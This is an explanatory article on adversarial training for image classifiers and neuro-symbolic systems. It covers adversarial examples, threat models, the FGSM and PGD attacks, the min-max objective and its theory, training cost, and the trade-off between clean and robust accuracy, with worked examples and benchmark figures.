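# Adversarial training of neural networks and neuro-symbolic systems

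## Adversarial examples, attackers and neuro-symbolic systems

Adversarial training hardens neural networks against people who tamper with their inputs. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph, for example as an ostrich. A smaller body of work applies it to neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, logic or search.

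### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and the labels run from 0 to 9. The network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. The loss measures how badly the network did on a given input. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so a network that assigns 0.9 to the correct digit has a loss of about 0.1, and one that assigns it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

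Training relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the training program shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation on an input image shows which way to change each pixel's value to raise the loss.

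In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used this to find what they named adversarial examples. Given an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ gets right, and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r) = l$, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a varied set of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between a pixel's darkest and brightest values. They succeeded on every network and image they tried.

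Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on handwritten digits altered in both ways. It got none right after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, but 51% right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1, even though the noise made the digits hardly readable.

They also found that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and gave the second network the adversarial examples they had made for the first. The effect was modest at the original strength, with an error of 5.9% on the second network, against 2.4% under random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. An attacker with a similar network may therefore not need the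 target network.

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple one that starts from a linear model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a change $\eta$ to the input shifts the score by $w^\top \eta$. If an attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

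For example, suppose a linear model scores a colour image of 150,000 values using weights that all have size 0.01, and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, it shifts by about 5.9. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them, and supported this by showing that attacks that assume linearity also fool deep networks.

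The basic weakness is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early attacks of this kind to work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004 research on spam filters showing that small edits to an email could get it past a linear classifier. They also credit Biggio and colleagues with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio's group came from computer security and, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online version 2017), studied how an attacker could slip malicious samples past a detector already in use.

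### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim that a network resists attack is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "ostrich" (a targeted attack). In some settings, only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, not a harmless program as malicious.

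A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and any defence built into it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, sometimes only the final label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the network's design but not its weights. Even with black-box access, recent attacks can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

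Researchers test defences mainly against white-box attackers. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a designer should assume the attacker knows everything about the mechanism except perhaps a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one, but not necessarily the reverse. Carlini and colleagues add that testers should tailor the attack to each defence.

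Attacks also differ in when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model before training ends, for example by adding mislabelled samples to the data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes the same pattern in an input to the trained model. Attacks that use adversarial examples are evasion attacks. The name "adversarial training" can therefore mislead, because the defender acts during training but the attacks come afterwards.

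### What the attacker may change

The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the attacker may make to an input. An attack on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if it finds some $\delta$ in $\Delta$ for which $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. The set has to be small enough that $y$ remains the correct label for every $x+\delta$, since otherwise a prediction other than $y$ could be correct.

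For images, most work limits the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms, or measures of length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value separately. An ordinary image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8 steps up or down, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

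The ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change to all the values in an image. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could change a single value by 127 steps or every value by about 2.3 steps. The ℓ∞ limit permits changing every value by 8 steps, which would give an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. A network's resistance under one limit therefore does not measure its resistance under the other.

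*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defences, adopted 8/255 and 0.5 as the standard limits for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models, still uses all three.

Real attackers don't keep to these limits. Vassilev and colleagues describe plainly visible changes that mislead classifiers, such as printed eyeglass frames for face recognition and stickers for road signs. They also report a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend using them because they are exact enough to test and because a network that fails against tiny changes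 will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Resisting tiny changes is therefore a minimum requirement, and a network that meets it may still be fooled by the eyeglass frames.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right when no attacker has altered them. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still gets right under a stated attack. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack confined to the perturbation set then makes it mislabel 350 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 55%. Benchmarks such as RobustBench and VanillaBench report both because a defence can raise one and lower the other.

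The 55% is an upper bound on the network's true robustness. A better attack might break another 50 images and lower the figure to 50%, and a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust. Finding the exact figure would require checking every change in the perturbation set, which Croce and colleagues note is NP-hard (intractable in general, as far as anyone knows) even for very small networks. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change in the set alters the model's answer. The share of inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on true robustness, and is often far below it.

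Random testing cannot replace an attack, because an attacker searches for rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### Neuro-symbolic systems

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or search. The network handles raw data such as images, and the symbolic part works with symbols, which are discrete facts such as "this digit is a 4". Researchers disagree about what the term covers. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) reserve it for systems that combine learning with logical reasoning. The computer scientist Henry Kautz used it more broadly and distinguished six types. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026)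 find that no classification is generally accepted. Three arrangements matter for adversarial training.

A network can feed symbols to a program. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an alarm that must sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network watches a camera and another reads a seismic sensor. If the networks give a burglary a probability of 0.9 and an earthquake 0.1, the program treats the two as independent and adds up the probabilities of the cases in which the rule calls for an alarm: both events (0.09), a burglary alone (0.81) and an earthquake alone (0.01). The total is 0.91. The program, rather than a network, computes the alarm's probability, so the answer always follows from the rule.

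Manhaeve and colleagues (2018) introduced a standard benchmark for this arrangement with *DeepProbLog*, a programming language in which a logic program uses a network's output probabilities as uncertain facts. The network reads two handwritten digits, and a one-line program adds them. The longer account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), explains that the training data gives only the sum for each pair of images, so the network has to learn the digits from the sums.

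A neural network can learn the wrong symbols even when the rule applied to them is correct. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. Its network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights but must still stop for people.

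Developers can instead put the rule into the loss. In the alarm example, a third network now predicts the alarm directly. If it gives the alarm a probability of 0.2 while the other two still output 0.9 and 0.1, its prediction conflicts with the rule, and training adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the three networks towards agreement. The system does not check the rule after training. Marra and colleagues stress that such a penalty encourages the rule but does not enforce it, because training can trade it off against other parts of the loss and it guarantees nothing about future inputs.

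Finally, a network can guide an explicit search, as in a program that plays a board game. The program examines sequences of moves and replies, but there are too many to examine them all. The network narrows the search by picking out promising moves and estimating who is winning. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the classic case. Kautz's scheme also includes AlphaGo, but the stricter definition would probably exclude it, since searching through moves is not logical reasoning in the usual sense.

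Adversarial training attacks a network while it is still learning, whether the network stands alone or is part of a neuro-symbolic system. At each step, the training program searches the perturbation set for changes to the input that make the current network fail. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answers on the altered inputs, and usually on clean ones too.

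## How adversarial training works

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean inputs small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into the form that most later work uses:

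$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the loss after the worst change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\Delta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, or in practice over the training examples. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this average as low as possible. The objective assumes a white-box attacker, who sees the weights and can pick a different change for each input, while the same weights must be used for every input.

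Objectives that minimize the largest loss go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. They suit this problem because they do not depend on any particular attack. If the largest loss for an image is below 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half, the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no such change can fool the network. Finding the largest loss exactly is intractable, however, so training relies on an attack that may miss it.

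### One training step

Training goes through the data in batches of about a hundred to a few thousand inputs. With each batch, the training program does four things:

1. It takes the clean inputs and their correct labels.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs the inner attack on every input, to find a damaging change $\delta$ for each.
3. It computes the loss on the altered inputs $x+\delta$, using the original labels.
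4. It holds the changes fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights to lower that loss.

The program then discards the altered inputs. By the time the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer fool the network, so the program attacks the image again. A fixed set of adversarial examples added to the training data would not adapt to the changing weights in this way. Some versions also include the loss on the clean inputs in the third step. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys many variants, which change the data, the attack or the loss but keep this loop.

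### Inner attacks with one step and with many

The cheapest common inner attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss near $x$ as a linear function of the change, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. As with a linear model, the worst change under an ℓ∞ limit then moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, here in the direction of its own gradient:

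$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. The attack takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

On handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, an otherwise accurate network had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training on equal parts clean and attacked digits, a network of the same kind had an error rate of 17.9% under the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two networks on digits with random changes of up to the same size, but the attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so such changes seldom produce difficult training examples.

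FGSM is weaker where the loss curves sharply within the perturbation set, because the gradient at the clean input is then a poor guide further out. Mądry and colleagues instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

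Here $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ takes any change that has left the perturbation set and moves it back to the nearest point inside. (The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss, hence the name.)

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses common settings for CIFAR-10, with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. If the attack has raised one pixel value by 7/255 and the next step adds 2/255, the total of 9/255 exceeds the limit, so the projection cuts it to 8/255. Programs usually also keep the altered pixel values between 0 and 1 so the result remains a valid image.

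PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation set rather than the clean input. This helps against gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks even though damaging inputs still exist. Random starts also vary the adversarial examples from one pass through the data to the next. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several starts within one training step, since each image gets a new start on every pass.

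The inner attack used in training strongly affects which attacks the network resists. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

### A worked example

A logistic classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, illustrates the whole procedure. It computes a score $s = w^\top x$, predicts +1 if the score is positive, and assigns +1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With weights $w = (3, -2, 1)$ and an input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ whose correct label is +1, the score is $1.5 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2$. The classifier therefore correctly predicts +1, with a probability of 0.77.

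To lower the score, the attacker decreases the inputs with positive weights and increases the one with a negative weight. Moving input $i$ by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so moving all three lowers it by $\varepsilon(3+2+1) = 6\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the score falls to 0.6 and the answer stays right, but with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it falls to −0.3 and the classifier makes an error. Because the score is linear, a single FGSM step finds the worst possible change.

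At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attacked input is $(0.25, 0.45, -0.15)$, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p = 0.43$. For an example labelled +1, a gradient step at learning rate 1 adds $(1-p)$ times the input to the weights. Here, that is 0.57 times the attacked input, or about $(0.14, 0.26, -0.09)$. The table compares this update with the one ordinary training would make on the clean input.

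| | Weights | Sum of weight sizes | Clean score | Worst-case score at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (3, −2, 1) | 6.00 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| After an update on the clean input | (3.12, −1.95, 1.02) | 6.09 | 1.27 | −0.25 |
| After an update on the attacked input | (3.14, −1.74, 0.91) | 5.80 | 1.31 | −0.13 |

Both updates raise the clean score, but the update on the attacked input raises the worst-case score by 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the other. The update on the attacked input shrinks the second and third weights, because the attack has pushed those two inputs to values where they count against the correct label. The attack's total effect is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so shrinking the weights reduces it. A second attack and update would bring the worst-case score to about 0.02, and no change within the limit could then make the classifier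 get this input wrong.

For a logistic classifier, the inner maximum even has an exact formula. The attacker always subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weight sizes, so training minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big)$$

This resembles L1 regularisation, a standard technique that adds to the loss a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary L1 penalty always applies, whereas this one is inside the logarithm and fades once the classifier gets the attacked input right by a wide margin.

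### Why training can follow the gradient at the worst input

The fourth step above holds the change $\delta$ fixed while it computes the gradient, although the worst change depends on the weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss on one input, and $\delta^*$ for the worst change at the current weights. If $\delta^*$ is the only worst change, then

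$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

To see why, we can plot two curves against the weights: the worst-case loss $\varphi$ and the loss at the fixed input $x+\delta^*$. They meet at the current weights. Everywhere else $\varphi$ is at least as high, because it is the maximum over all allowed changes, including $\delta^*$. Two smooth curves that meet without crossing have the same slope where they meet. The logistic example is consistent with this because the update doesn't change the sign of any weight, so the worst change stays the same.

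The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights. Many networks violate this assumption because they use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

A subtler problem arises when several changes tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues also stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied changes would lower the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple counterexample with one weight $w$, a change $\delta$ that the attacker picks between −1 and 1, and a loss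 of $w\delta$. The worst-case loss is therefore $|w|$. At $w = 0$ every $\delta$ gives a loss of 0, so they all tie. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and training lowers the weight to, say, −0.1. The worst-case loss, now reached at $\delta = -1$, has risen from 0 to 0.1. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but does not prevent it.

The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and its conclusion was that moving the opposite way lowers it. But when several adversarial examples tie for the highest loss, both directions can raise it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a step that makes a network less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others for the same input.

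Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses several worst changes per input and takes the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the counterexample, the gradients for $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ average to zero, so the weight correctly stays at its best value. On CIFAR-10, their method made networks robust faster early in training, but only when the networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. The method has not yet replaced PGD training, which still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain this result.

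### When the inner attack misses the worst input

PGD may stop at a local maximum, an input with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the perturbation set. Danskin's theorem then no longer applies to the whole set. Mądry and colleagues make a weaker argument by applying the theorem only to a region where the local maximum is the highest point. The update then reduces the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, but the loss may rise in the rest of the set.

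How much this matters depends on how much worse the missed inputs are. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the set, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients would not find much worse inputs than PGD does. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out isolated, far worse inputs that gradients do not lead to. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but finds good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

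A bad choice of input can also stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is zero, so the weights stop moving. A milder form of this occurs in the logistic classifier, whose update is proportional to $1-p$. If the attack stops at an input where the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.999, the weights barely move, even if the attack missed far more damaging inputs.

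Even a perfect search for the highest loss may not find an input that the network misclassifies, even when one exists. Suppose there are three labels and two possible changes to an image. The first change gives the correct label a probability of 0.34 and the two wrong labels 0.33 each, so the network is still right, with a loss of 1.08. The second gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so the network is wrong, but with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss chooses the first change and misses the error caused by the second.

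*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker and the network different goals. For each wrong label, the attack looks for the change to the input that most increases the gap between that label's score and the correct label's. Training then uses the change with the largest gap, while the network still minimises the ordinary loss. Cevher explains that the loss is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it helps the network, but raising it does not necessarily help the attacker. In the slides' comparison, the new method avoided the late decline in robust accuracy that often occurs in PGD training. It requires a separate search for every wrong label, which means nine searches on CIFAR-10.

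Alternating between attacks and updates may also fail to converge. For example, an input feature might average +0.1 for label +1 and −0.1 for label −1, with an attacker able to shift it by 0.25. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it against the correct label, which moves the average for label +1 to −0.15. If training then fits the attacked data completely, the weight turns negative. The attacker reverses direction, the average for label +1 becomes +0.35, and the weight turns positive again. The stable solution is to give the feature zero weight.

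*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the attacker and the classifier take turns responding fully to each other, training may not converge even for a linear classifier that has a robust solution. Ordinary adversarial training takes small steps instead, but *AT-Field* (2026) proves that under gradient descent, examples in different batches can still move the weights in cycles. These proofs do not show that training usually fails to converge, and Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily in their experiments.

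### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with a large ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and an inner attack of 40 steps. A network with ordinary training classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts.

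CIFAR-10 proved much harder. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and seven attack steps, adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% robust accuracy under a stronger set of attacks.

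The digit network learned to use only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer (small grids of weights that slide over the image), and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Together with ReLU, such a filter sets every pixel below a threshold to zero. Almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a threshold can erase many small changes and keep the digit. Photographs have no such division, which may partly explain the gap between the two datasets. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

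Larger networks also did better under PGD training. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the training points, not just the points themselves, which can require a more complicated boundary. Small digit-recognition networks that learned well under ordinary training gave every image the same label under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%.

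Accuracy on the digits dropped sharply once the attacker could make changes slightly larger than the 0.3 used in training.

### The cost of a training step

Most of the extra computation goes into the inner attack, because every attack step needs its own passes through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass. An attack step takes only two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights.

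Ten attack steps therefore take 20 units of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss that combines clean and attacked inputs, which adds one unit for a forward pass during the attack and six for the final loss and update. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute of an ordinary step. Training on the attacked inputs alone would take 23 units, slightly less than eight times the compute of an ordinary step.

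Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, give a rougher rule that training with a $K$-step inner attack takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they measured 5,418 minutes for training with seven attack steps and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a factor of about 6.9. Earlier groups had used between 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

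### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this cost. Ordinary training already runs a backward pass to get the gradient for the weights, and the same pass can supply the gradient for the image at almost no extra expense. Their method uses both:

1. Run the network forward and backward on the current altered images $x+\delta$.
2. Use the gradient for the weights to update the weights.
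3. Use the gradient for the images to update $\delta$, with a step of size $\varepsilon$, and cut the result off at the limit.
4. Repeat with the same batch, $m$ times in all, then move to the next batch and start from the last $\delta$.

One backward pass gives only one attack step, so the method repeats each batch $m$ times to build up a stronger attack. To keep the total work constant, it makes $m$ times fewer passes through the dataset. With $m = 8$, 25 passes replace 200. PGD takes several attack steps with the weights fixed before each update, whereas this method updates the weights and the attack together. Each attack step therefore uses a slightly outdated gradient, computed just before the latest weight update.

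This shortcut cost little on CIFAR-10, as the results of Shafahi and colleagues show:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, each batch used 2 times | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, each batch used 8 times | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, each batch used 10 times | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
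| PGD with 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, free training was about seven times faster than PGD training and produced a network that was slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. Ten repeats lowered clean accuracy further without improving robustness. Stronger attacks, with 100 steps or ten random restarts, lowered the eight-repeat network's robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network in about two days on four graphics processors, and it was 40% accurate under PGD attacks.

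"Free" here means that the method takes no more computation than ordinary training on the same long schedule. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the method still took more than ten hours to train on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training could finish in minutes with a faster recipe. Researchers still use free training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how attacks carry over between models, used it to train its robust networks.

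## Combining clean and adversarial inputs, and the cost in accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, lost about eight percentage points. The size of the drop depends partly on the loss, which can use attacked inputs, clean inputs or both. Researchers have combined the two in several ways but disagree about whether any method could avoid the drop entirely.

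### Weighted sums and mixed batches

Goodfellow and colleagues gave every image two terms in the loss, one for the clean version and one for the attacked version:

$$\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the FGSM change and $\alpha$ is the weight of the clean loss. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, their first guess, and kept it because it worked well enough.

Clean accuracy rose in these early experiments on handwritten digits. The first network already used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on quirks of the training data. Adversarial training lowered its clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had a clean error of 1.14% after ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five adversarial training runs. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works as a regulariser, meaning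 it keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

The benefit disappeared on ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used mixed batches, in which each image appears in only one version. From a batch of $m$ images, they attacked $k$ and left the rest clean. The loss is a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda\sum_{\text{attacked}} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\right)$$

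They used $m=32$, $k=16$ and $\lambda=0.3$. The attacked images therefore made up half of each batch but carried only 23% of the weight in the loss.

The attack they used in training took a single step towards the label the network rated least likely. They avoided FGSM because of what they named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change to the image, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the label from that change. A network trained against FGSM classified 87.0% of FGSM-attacked images correctly at a limit of 16/255, but only 76.6% of clean ones.

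Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of attacked images per batch:

| Attacked images in a batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Replacing more than half of each batch with adversarial examples gave almost no extra protection and lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that regularisation no longer helped because ImageNet networks still made many errors on their training images, so they had little to gain from a further constraint.

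The loss of accuracy seems small, but the training gave only weak protection. When the attack took many small steps towards the least likely label, an adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly at the same limit, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary one. The ImageNet experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much accuracy a network would lose by resisting strong attacks.

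### Adversarial inputs alone

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term and trained only on inputs altered by PGD. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) checked whether this choice explained the loss of clean accuracy. They trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ∞ limits, using batches that were either fully attacked or half clean and half attacked, and tested each network at the limit used in its training. An ordinarily trained network had 92.2% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at all three limits.

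| Limit | Clean accuracy, half-and-half | Clean accuracy, attacked only | Robust accuracy, half-and-half | Robust accuracy, attacked only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

At 8/255, adding clean images raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4. Clean accuracy was still 7.5 points below that of ordinary training. Mixing lets a developer adjust the balance between the two kinds of accuracy, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

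A newer version of the idea draws the perturbation limit at random during training, with zero as one of the options. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that doubling the sampling weight of the zero limit raised a large network's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% and lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. For a smaller network both figures rose slightly, so a gain in clean accuracy does not always reduce robust accuracy.

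### TRADES

TRADES separates the two goals within the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a network can fail under attack for two reasons. It may already get the clean input wrong, or it may get the clean input right but have a decision boundary (the border between the regions it assigns to different labels) so close that an attacker can push the input across. The robust error is the sum of the two:

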